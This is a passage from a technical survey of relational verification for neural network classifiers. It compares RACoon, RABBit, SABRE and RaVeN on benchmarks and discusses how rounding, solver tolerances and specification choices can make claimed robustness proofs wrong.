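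Joint tuning keeps α₁ = 0 but moves α₂ to 1. With weights of 99/101 and 2/101, this raises G to about −1.564. Tuning image 2 alone would not select α₂ = 1, because that slope lowers the separate bound from −18 to −70. But at (−6, 6), where image 1 has its lowest margin, the same slope raises the lower bound on m₂ from 0 to 20.

The result equals that of the triangle program because tuning the slopes and weights here solves the dual of that program. The property stays unproved because RACoon has no constraint that makes ReLU(u₁) at least as large as ReLU(u₂). Banerjee and Singh describe RACoon as using dependencies between executions at all layers. The joint objective does influence the slopes at every layer, but the executions are linked only through δ and the weights.

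### From small groups to an accuracy bound

A proof about one group of images does not yet give a bound on worst-case UAP accuracy over all k. A set of 20 images has more than a million non-empty subsets, far too many to tune separately. RACoon works as follows:

- It runs an ordinary verifier on each image and sets aside those proved robust individually. They count as correct under every δ.
- It ranks the remaining images by their lower bounds and keeps the six closest to a proof.
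- It tunes the slopes for every group of up to four of these six images, which makes 56 groups.
- It gives all the resulting linear bounds to a MILP, which searches for the δ that leaves the fewest images certifiably correct.

Each of the six images belongs to 26 groups, so it has up to 26 tuned bounds in addition to its original one. All of these bounds hold for every δ, so the MILP can use them together. Because the MILP keeps the original bounds, its result is never worse than that of Zeng and colleagues' input-output formulation. As in that formulation, the number of integer variables does not grow with network size.

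A ten-class classifier has nine rival classes per image, so a group of four images has 9⁴ = 6,561 combinations of rivals, each of which could have its own best slopes. RACoon tunes the slopes for only one combination, made up of the rival with the lowest initial bound for each image, and reuses them for the other rivals. This is still sound because the slopes are admissible for every rival.

In tests on four MNIST networks, allowing groups of three and four as well as pairs raised certified accuracy by at most one percentage point. Tuning more images helped much more. On one network, tuning seven images instead of two raised certified accuracy from 55.5 to 69.5 percent.

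### How much joint tuning adds

Banerjee and Singh tested RACoon on seven MNIST and seven CIFAR-10 networks, with up to 2.5 million parameters. They used 20 images per property for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10, and averaged the results over ten random sets. The baselines were an ordinary verifier and the input-output formulation. The table also includes a stronger comparison from the paper's appendix, in which α-CROWN tunes its bounds for each image separately before the MILP. COLT, IBP and DiffAI are training methods designed to make networks easier to verify, while PGD is ordinary adversarial training.

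| Network and training | ε | Fixed slopes, shared δ (%) | Slopes tuned per image, shared δ (%) | RACoon (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST ConvSmall, standard | 0.08 | 48.0 | 50.5 | 54.0 |
| MNIST ConvSmall, COLT | 0.15 | 69.0 | 72.5 | 85.5 |
| MNIST IBPMedium, IBP | 0.20 | 82.0 | 91.0 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, PGD | 3/255 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 29.0 |
| CIFAR-10 IBPSmall, IBP | 6/255 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 39.0 |
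| CIFAR-10 ConvBig, DiffAI | 3/255 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Across all 14 networks, RACoon gains about 10 points on average over the fixed-slope method, and slightly less than half of that comes from joint tuning. Its headline gain of 22 points on CIFAR-10 is on the IBPSmall network, but 12 of those points come from tuning each image separately. Joint tuning accounts for 13 of the 16.5 points gained on the COLT network and none of the gain on ConvBig.

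RACoon needed less than 8 seconds for 20 MNIST images and less than 12 seconds for 10 CIFAR-10 images. Its running time grows slowly with k because the number of groups does not depend on k. With 50 MNIST images, it was sometimes faster than the fixed-slope method, which does not remove images that have been proved individually before solving the MILP.

However, fixing the number of groups can limit the gain when there are many images. On the MNIST network with standard training, the gain over the fixed-slope method fell from 6 points with 20 images to 1 point with 50, probably because the ordinary verifier leaves about 30 of the 50 images unproved and RACoon tunes only six. On the COLT network, the gain stayed near 16 points.

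### Splitting on neurons

RACoon relaxes every unstable ReLU and makes a single pass. Branch and bound instead splits a problem whose bound is negative into cases, bounds each case, and splits again where necessary. For a ReLU with input z, the cases are z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it no longer needs a relaxation. A verifier can also split the input region, as long as the pieces together cover every permitted tuple.

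*Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) combines this splitting with RACoon's joint bounds. One of RABBit's two procedures, "strong bounding", treats a group of n images as inputs to a product network made of n copies of the original. It scores the unstable ReLUs in all the copies by how much splitting each one should help, and splits those with the highest scores. Each resulting case then gets a joint bound with its own slopes and weights.

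The verifier adds the condition that defines each case to the bound using another multiplier, β. If the case assumes z ≤ 0, the verifier can add βz to a lower bound for any β ≥ 0, because this term is never positive. If the case assumes z ≥ 0, it subtracts βz instead. By the same weak duality argument, every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so gradient ascent can again stop early. If every case has a bound of at least 0, no perturbation fools the whole group.

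A single split on u₂ is enough for the running example:

- If u₂ ≤ 0, then ReLU(u₂) = 0 and m₂ = 2·ReLU(v₂) ≥ 0.
- If u₂ ≥ 0, then ReLU(u₂) = u₂ and m₂ ≥ −2u₂. Choosing slope 1 for ReLU(u₁) gives m₁ ≥ 2u₁ − 2, since the upper line for ReLU(v₁) never exceeds 1. With equal weights, the average of the two lower bounds is u₁ − u₂ − 1 = 5.

The larger margin is therefore at least 0 in both cases, which proves the property. Splitting each execution separately cannot prove it, because each image has some perturbation that makes the network misclassify it.

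A disadvantage of strong bounding is that its cases multiply across copies. If there is time for m cases and the splits are spread evenly over n copies, each copy gets only about m^(1/n) cases. Analyzing the copies independently gives each one m/n. With 10,000 cases and four copies, each copy gets 10 cases under strong bounding, compared with 2,500 under independent analysis.

RABBit's other procedure, "strong branching", therefore splits each execution independently. It takes the coefficients L of a linear bound from RACoon, keeps them fixed, and uses branch and bound to search for the highest constant b it can prove in mᵢ(δ) ≥ L·δ + b. However many cases this takes, the result is one linear bound with a better constant, so the final MILP stays small. Strong branching wouldn't help in the running example, because RACoon's two linear bounds already touch the true margins at (−6, 6) and their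 constants cannot rise. Deeper networks leave more room for improvement because the relaxation errors build up.

### Combining the results into a count

RABBit first runs RACoon, then strong branching on selected images, and then strong bounding on one group after another until time runs out. The final MILP has a 0/1 variable zᵢ for each image that is not yet proved, where zᵢ = 1 means that the image is certifiably correct. Strong branching improves the linear bounds that determine zᵢ. Each group S that strong bounding proves adds the constraint

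Σ_{i∈S} zᵢ ≥ 1,

because at least one image in S is correct under every δ.

Combining these constraints can strengthen the guarantee. Suppose four images are unproved individually, but RABBit has proved for each of the six pairs that no perturbation fools both images. Then no perturbation can fool more than one of the four, so at least three are classified correctly. If RABBit has proved this only for the pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the guarantee is one correct image, because classifying image 2 correctly is enough to satisfy both constraints.

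### RABBit's results

Suresh and colleagues tested ten properties per network, with 50 images per property. Each verifier had 50 minutes per property, an average of one minute per image. The baselines included RACoon, the input-output formulation and three branch-and-bound verifiers that treat each image separately (α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and GCP-CROWN). Each row of the table gives the best result from those three. SABR and CITRUS are other training methods that aid verification.

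| Network and training | ε | RACoon (%) | Best separate branch and bound (%) | RABBit (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, standard | 1/255 | 45.4 | 62.2 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, DiffAI | 5/255 | 51.6 | 55.0 | 59.8 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, SABR | 2/255 | 78.2 | 80.0 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, CITRUS | 2/255 | 78.8 | 79.6 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig, DiffAI | 2/255 | 54.8 | 61.6 | 63.0 |
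| MNIST ConvSmall, standard | 0.07 | 60.6 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| MNIST ConvSmall, DiffAI | 0.13 | 58.4 | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| MNIST ConvSmall, SABR | 0.15 | 45.8 | 60.2 | 63.4 |
| MNIST ConvSmall, CITRUS | 0.15 | 44.6 | 73.0 | 74.6 |

RABBit beats RACoon by 4.8 to 30 points, but most of that gain has little to do with relations between executions. The best separate verifier ignores the shared perturbation and still beats RACoon in every row. RACoon makes one quick pass and leaves most of the 50 minutes unused. RABBit's gain over the best separate verifier, 0.6 to 4.8 points, is a fairer measure of what relational reasoning adds.

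Suresh and colleagues left RaVeN out of the main comparison because its constraints at every layer limit the number of executions it can handle. They included it in a smaller test with five images per property. RaVeN scored up to 3 points higher than RACoon in that test and never lower, although they say that RACoon maintains RaVeN's precision. This fits the running example, where RACoon lacks the constraint on differences. RABBit beat RaVeN by 3 to 16 points on the same five networks.

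### Splitting on differences

In 2026, Fukuda and colleagues built a branch-and-bound tool, SABRE, on top of RaVeN. It handles global robustness with an output tolerance τ, so it always compares two executions. If RaVeN cannot prove the tolerance, SABRE splits on the sign of the difference between a neuron's inputs in the two executions. One case assumes that the input in the first execution is at least as large as in the second, and the other assumes the reverse.

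Suppose the difference Δ before a ReLU ranges over [l, u], with l < 0 < u. RaVeN encloses the difference after the ReLU between two sloping lines, and the area between them is (u − l)²/2. If we split on the sign of Δ, the difference after the ReLU lies between 0 and Δ in each case. The two cases form triangles with a total area of (l² + u²)/2, which is |l|·u less than before. For the range [−0.4, 0.4], the area falls from 0.32 to 0.16. For [−0.1, 0.7], which has the same width, it falls only to 0.25.

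SABRE bounds each case with a linear program that contains both executions, their differences and the signs assumed so far. The objective of this program's dual is a sum with separate terms for each neuron. To choose the next split, SABRE estimates how splitting on each difference would change those terms and picks the difference with the largest estimated improvement. This avoids solving two new linear programs for every candidate, and a bad estimate wastes time without making a proof invalid.

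When the bound exceeds τ, the linear program also supplies a pair of inputs, which SABRE checks by running the real network. The search ends if the pair violates the property; otherwise, SABRE splits again. RACoon and RABBit have no such check and return only a lower bound on accuracy.

### Neurons or differences?

Fukuda and colleagues could not compare SABRE with RABBit directly because RABBit handles universal perturbations, so they built two variants of their own tool that split on individual neurons. A third variant splits on randomly chosen differences. Every variant starts with RaVeN, and the last three columns of the table count only the additional problems solved.

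| Benchmark | Problems | Time limit (minutes) | RaVeN alone | SABRE adds | Better neuron variant adds | Random differences add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 7 | 42 | 67 | 12 | 44 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 10 | 31 | 54 | 27 | 44 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 10 | 23 | 27 | 8 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 30 to 120 | 10 | 23 | 31 | 8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 117 | 30 to 120 | 9 | 33 | 24 | 9 |

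The networks have between 305 and 9,518 neurons. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two inputs may differ by up to 3/256 per pixel and must lie within 2/256 to 12/256 of a known image, so each problem covers only a small region.

Splitting on differences works better than splitting on neurons on four of the five benchmarks. On ACAS Xu, even randomly chosen differences beat the better neuron variant, 44 to 12, so the advantage there comes largely from splitting on differences rather than from how SABRE chooses them. The choice matters more on GTSRB, where random differences add only 9 problems and SABRE's selection adds 33.

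CIFAR-10 is the exception, and the result depends on the distance between the inputs. At 1/256, each neuron variant added 16 problems and SABRE only 5. At 3/256, each neuron variant added 4 and SABRE 8. Based on the area calculation, this may be because halving the range of a difference cuts the area a split removes to a quarter. Fukuda and colleagues add that the CIFAR-10 network has many more unstable ReLUs than the other convolutional networks, so each split on a difference makes only a small local improvement.

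SABRE's advantage over the neuron variants also depends on how many input dimensions can change. On a sample of 45 problems, SABRE solved 41 and the neuron variants 40 and 39 when only an eighth of the dimensions could change. When all of them could change, SABRE solved 24 and the neuron variants 17 and 15.

This does not show that splitting on differences is better for universal perturbations. In the running example, u₁ − u₂ is always 6 and v₁ − v₂ is always −9, so splitting on their signs adds no information. One split on the neuron u₂ completes the proof.

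### Complete in principle, unsolved in practice

A verifier is complete if, given unlimited time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. Splitting on neurons can make a verifier complete for ReLU networks, because once the search has fixed the sign of every ReLU input in every execution, each case is an exact linear program. Banerjee and Singh point out that one could build a complete relational verifier this way, using RACoon to compute the bounds. But two copies of an ACAS Xu network have 600 ReLUs in total, so there could be as many as 2⁶⁰⁰ cases.

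Suresh and colleagues state that RABBit, as implemented, is incomplete. It examines only groups drawn from a limited selection of images (10 for CIFAR-10 and 24 for MNIST), and it may time out before finishing a group.

Splitting only on differences is incomplete even with unlimited time. Suppose a network has one input x in [−1, 1] and two hidden neurons that both compute ReLU(x), with output weights of 1 and −1. The output is always 0, so the outputs of two executions never differ. Suppose also that the two inputs differ by up to 0.1 and the first is larger. Each hidden difference may then lie between 0 and 0.1, and the relaxation does not force the two differences to be equal. The bound on the output difference therefore stays at ±0.1, even though the sign of every difference is known and no splits remain. Splitting on the sign of x in each execution would give exactly 0.

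Within its time limits, SABRE solved 319 of the 817 problems, including the 115 that RaVeN solved on its own. The paper's totals do not separate proofs from counterexamples. The other 498 problems remain undecided, and for most of them the search had probably explored only a tiny part of the possible cases. On the convolutional MNIST network, which has 9,518 neurons, the problems that SABRE solved needed about 28 cases on average. Fukuda and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of split in one search, but they have not yet worked out when to switch between them.

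## What can make a claimed proof wrong in practice?

A false proof is more dangerous than an "unknown" result because people stop looking for a violation. False proofs can arise in four ways: the written property differs from the intended one, an abstract transformer is unsound, the program implements a sound transformer incorrectly, or rounding errors invalidate the arithmetic.

### Whether a tie counts as correct

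Constraints on differences, such as RaVeN's, can prove that the larger margin in the running example is never below 0, but this proves the property only if a tie counts as correct. At the perturbation δ = (0, 6), both copies of the network output (0, 0), so the classes tie. Singh and colleagues use the same example in their 2025 monograph but require the correct class to score strictly higher, which makes δ = (0, 6) a counterexample.

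Ties are common in this example. Both margins are 0 throughout the triangle of perturbations with corners (−5, −2), (3, 6) and (−1, 6), which covers one ninth of the box.

A deployed classifier has to return something for the ties in that triangle. If it always picks class 1, or always picks class 2, it classifies the image of that class correctly, so the property still holds. A classifier that rejects ties or breaks them at random can fail on both images at once.

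Papers differ on whether to accept a margin of 0. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) accepts it, while *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) requires a positive margin. A user can easily overlook this choice when writing the negation of Ψ for a solver. In this example, "both margins are below 0" has no solution, but "both margins are at most 0" has many.

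Other specification errors are larger, such as the "and" in RACoon's formal encoding and Boetius and Leue's monotonicity example. In both cases, even a flawless verifier would have checked the wrong property.

### Checking transformers automatically

Developers usually prove by hand that an abstract transformer is sound. *ConstraintFlow* (Avaljot Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) automates these proofs with a small programming language for verifiers. The developer writes the constraints attached to each neuron, an abstract transformer for each operation, and the order in which the analysis visits the neurons. DeepPoly takes 13 lines in this language, while the existing implementation takes thousands of lines of C.

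For each branch of a transformer, the tool asks an SMT solver (a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution) to look for a counterexample. Take the upper line for an unstable ReLU with input x in [l, u]. The solver looks for numbers with l ≤ x ≤ u and

max(0, x) > u(x − l)/(u − l).

For a ReLU whose input x lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the line u(x − l)/(u − l) is a sound upper bound because no input in that range makes the ReLU's output exceed it. If the developer forgets the constant term and writes ux/(u − l), a solver searching for violations can return l = −1, u = 1 and x = −1. The ReLU outputs 0 there, but the supposed upper bound is −0.5.

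DeepPoly's backward substitution is harder to check because the number of steps depends on the network. In ConstraintFlow, the developer supplies an invariant, a condition that every step preserves. For a lower bound on neuron n, the invariant is that the current expression e never exceeds n. It holds at the start, where e is the exact affine formula for n. Each step replaces a neuron by its lower bound if its coefficient is non-negative and by its upper bound otherwise, which never increases e. The solver checks that a single step preserves the invariant, and it then holds for any number of layers by induction.

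The successor, *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025), adds formal semantics for the language and a proof that the checking procedure, ProveSound, is sound. ProveSound uses a "symbolic DNN", which represents every piece of a network on which a transformer could run. Encoding a whole network would overwhelm the solver, since 10⁴ neurons already allow about 10⁸ edges. The paper claims proofs for networks with any number of layers, each with millions of parameters, but both papers describe the verification as bounded. For example, the 2024 query for max-pooling contains a separate condition for each of the m inputs, so the user has to fix m.

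The 2025 definition of soundness concerns one operation in one network, and the verifiers that the 2024 paper lists (DeepPoly, CROWN, DeepZ, RefineZono, Vegas and interval propagation) analyse one execution at a time. Soundness checks of this kind are enough for a relational verifier that uses a cross product, which is sound if each copy's region is sound. A verifier that bounds differences must also check that ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) lies between the claimed lines whenever x and y lie in their ranges and l ≤ x − y ≤ u. This condition has only four sign cases and should be easy for the same solvers. The language would also need a way to name the same neuron in the other copy, because the printed DeepPoly specification refers only to the current neuron and its inputs. Athavale and colleagues machine-checked one relational component, TwoSafe's input encoding, but they used the proof assistant Isabelle.

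A verified rule can still fail when a program runs it. In the printed DeepPoly specification, a neuron with the range [0, 0], such as a pruned neuron, fails both tests, l > 0 and u < 0. It then reaches the formula for unstable neurons, which divides by u − l = 0. The 2024 text gives the first test as l ≥ 0, which would avoid the problem.

### Floating-point networks

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of binary digits, and they round the result of each operation. The order of operations can therefore change the answer. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3).

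Floating-point error may make the verifier's own bounds slightly too high. Jia and Rinard (2020) gave early evidence of this danger in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, with techniques that find concrete cases in which two verifiers are unsound.

A proof can be wrong about the deployed network even if the verifier computes exactly, because the proof describes a function on real numbers and the deployed network runs as a floating-point program. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if it bounds the real-valued function and practically sound if it bounds every output of the deployed program. They prove that interval analysis can be theoretically sound and still miss an output of the deployed program if that program adds numbers in a different order from the verifier. This can happen even with a sum of constants. The order depends on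 the software library, the processor and the number of inputs processed together, and it can change from run to run.

To test existing tools, researchers altered a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the number format or on the order of additions. The same altered network could classify 98.11 percent or 0.11 percent of the test images correctly, depending on the environment. They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images that a practically sound verifier would not have certified.

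Every configuration passed the easiest of the three tests on order. Four passed the second, which Szász and colleagues attributed to luck. None passed the third order test or the test on number format. The third order test is the most hypothetical, because none of the eight environments they tried triggered the altered behaviour.

An attacker built these networks deliberately. In an ordinary network, rounding normally shifts the scores only slightly, so it mainly threatens proofs that guarantee only a small margin. If rounding moves each score by at most η, it moves a margin by at most 2η. A proof that a margin is always at least 2η therefore guarantees that the margin is never negative in the deployed network. A proven bound of 0 doesn't guarantee this unless η is 0.

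In a relational property, rounding also affects the link between the inputs. Suppose an attacker adds 2.1 to the first coordinates of the two images in the running example, which are 14 and 11. In 64-bit arithmetic, the stored results differ by about 3 + 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ instead of 3. This pair violates the equation in Φ, so the proof does not cover it, even though the attacker applied the same perturbation to both images. Replacing the equation with a narrow interval for the difference would make Φ include such pairs.

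The executions may also run in different environments. A bank might score two applicants on different servers, or a developer might compare a network in a data centre with its compressed copy on a phone. Difference tracking can prove that a network gives exactly the same outputs as an identical copy, but the outputs of two real deployments can still differ in their last digits.

### A bound of exactly zero

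RaVeN ends by giving a MILP to a commercial solver, Gurobi. Such solvers compute in floating point and accept solutions that violate each constraint by up to a small tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 10⁻⁶. In the running example, the solver may then let ReLU(u₁) fall 10⁻⁶ below ReLU(u₂), and ReLU(v₂) fall 10⁻⁶ below ReLU(v₁), although the difference constraints forbid both. Since

m₁ + m₂ = 2(ReLU(u₁) − ReLU(u₂)) + 2(ReLU(v₂) − ReLU(v₁)),

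the sum can drop to −4 × 10⁻⁶ and the larger margin to −2 × 10⁻⁶.

A tool that requires a bound of at least 0 would then leave a true property unproved. A tool that treats −2 × 10⁻⁶ as 0 would prove it, but would also accept false properties. Suppose the network had a third class whose score is always 10⁻⁶. Throughout the triangle of ties, that class would score higher than the correct one in both executions, so about a ninth of all perturbations would make the network misclassify both images. The margins there would be −10⁻⁶, which this tool also treats as 0.

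Demanding a clearly positive bound would be safe, but no sound analysis could then prove the running example, because its true minimum is 0.

There is little direct evidence of solver errors in relational verification. Tsao and Talbot compared Gurobi with IBEX, a solver that returns intervals guaranteed to contain a true solution, on a problem with six unknown angles. Three of Gurobi's six values lay outside the corresponding intervals. The largest discrepancy was only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the problem contains sines and cosines, unlike the programs that RaVeN solves. The tolerance is a much larger source of error than these discrepancies.

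### Rounding outwards

The standard remedy for rounding errors inside the verifier is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With three decimals, for example, 1/3 becomes the interval [0.333, 0.334]. The exact result of each operation then stays inside the computed interval, though the bounds are slightly wider.

The main drawback of rounding outwards is that it slows verification. Tsao and Talbot ran several verifiers on nine small benchmark problems, with a limit of five minutes per problem and the tools' adversarial attacks switched off. PyRAT, one of the few verifiers that round outwards, finished only one problem in its sound mode. Tsao and Talbot attribute this to the overhead of switching the processor between rounding modes. PyRAT's version for graphics processors cannot control rounding because its underlying library does not allow it. That version finished three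 problems, but two of its answers were false proofs.

α,β-CROWN also returned two false proofs on the ordinary processor. It had made no errors on this benchmark in the 2025 competition, where its configuration included attacks. Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to rounding, though their results do not rule out ordinary bugs. Their own solver, JET, rounds outwards on graphics processors too and gave no wrong answers. It finished only two of the nine problems, however, both by finding counterexamples, so the experiment does not yet include a single safety proof from JET.

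Some relational methods could limit the extra computation that outward rounding requires. RACoon's bound is valid for any admissible slopes and weights, so a tool could search for good ones in fast arithmetic and round outwards only in a final pass. That pass would have to recompute the neuron ranges as well as the last formula.

Outward rounding keeps a proof sound for the real-valued network. Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis is sound for the deployed program if it follows the program's fixed order of operations and number format. If the order varies, the verifier must find an order that gives the lowest possible output, a problem they suspect is NP-hard. They offer no practically sound verifier but mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising alternative because its rounding error has a known bound.

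### Proofs that another program can check

A bug in the verifier can make a claimed proof wrong even if the verifier rounds carefully. A counterexample is easy to check, since anyone can run the network on it. To make proofs checkable too, some verifiers write out each step for a separate program to check. Users then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier. Marabou can produce such proofs, but they grow with the number of case splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons.

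Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose to shorten the proofs by verifying a smaller, abstract network. Their proof has two independent parts:

- If the abstract network has no violation, then neither does the original.
- The abstract network has no violation.

The first part of the proof concerns the construction of the abstract network, and Marabou can supply the second part. CORA, a toolbox that merges neurons with similar ranges, constructs the abstract network. In one example, three hidden neurons have ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and output weights 1, 1 and −5. CORA removes them and adds their combined contribution, [−0.55, −0.45], to the bias of the output neuron. This bias is therefore an interval, and the abstract network's output for each input is a set that contains the original network's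 output.

The checker receives the original network, the property and the abstract network. It rebuilds the intermediate steps and confirms that each merge follows the rule. Exact arithmetic is practical for the checker because it doesn't have to search for the abstraction.

In the example, the paper gives the abstract network's output range as [−0.05, 0.45], but interval arithmetic on the printed numbers, −5·[0.18, 0.22] + [1.4, 2] + [−0.55, −0.45], gives [−0.25, 0.65]. A checker that recomputed this step would reject the printed range.

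Elboher and colleagues describe the scheme as work in progress and have not yet implemented or evaluated it. It also covers only one network at a time.

### A certificate for a joint region

The same separation suits relational properties. One part of the proof would show that the joint output region contains every tuple of outputs that Φ permits, and the other that no tuple in the region violates Ψ. A checkable certificate would have to contain:

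- The exact weights of all the networks, together with Φ and Ψ, including the treatment of ties.
- The abstract element after each layer of each execution, with the slopes chosen for unstable ReLUs, so that the checker can confirm one layer at a time.
- Every link between executions that the proof uses, such as a common input symbol or a difference bound, with the rule that justifies it. The checker must reject a link that reuses one execution's fresh ReLU symbol in another.
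- The multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction with the negation of Ψ. If the verifier split the problem, the certificate needs the whole tree of cases and multipliers for each final case.
- A bound on the rounding error, or the number format and order of operations, if the claim is about deployed networks.

For the running example, the part that rules out a violation consists only of the equations u₁ − u₂ = 6 and v₂ − v₁ = 9, the fact that a ReLU never decreases as its input grows, and a weight of 1 for each margin. The checker adds whole numbers and gets a bound of exactly 0, so the solver's tolerance no longer matters.

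Larger certificates could also omit most of the difference bounds, because the checker needs only the bounds with a non-zero multiplier and the earlier bounds used to derive them.

Marabou may already be able to produce certified relational proofs. In their 2024 work on global robustness, Athavale and colleagues gave it a product network, which it treats as a single network, so its existing proof format should apply, at least in principle. But the product network has twice as many neurons as the original, which squares the worst-case number of splits in the proof.
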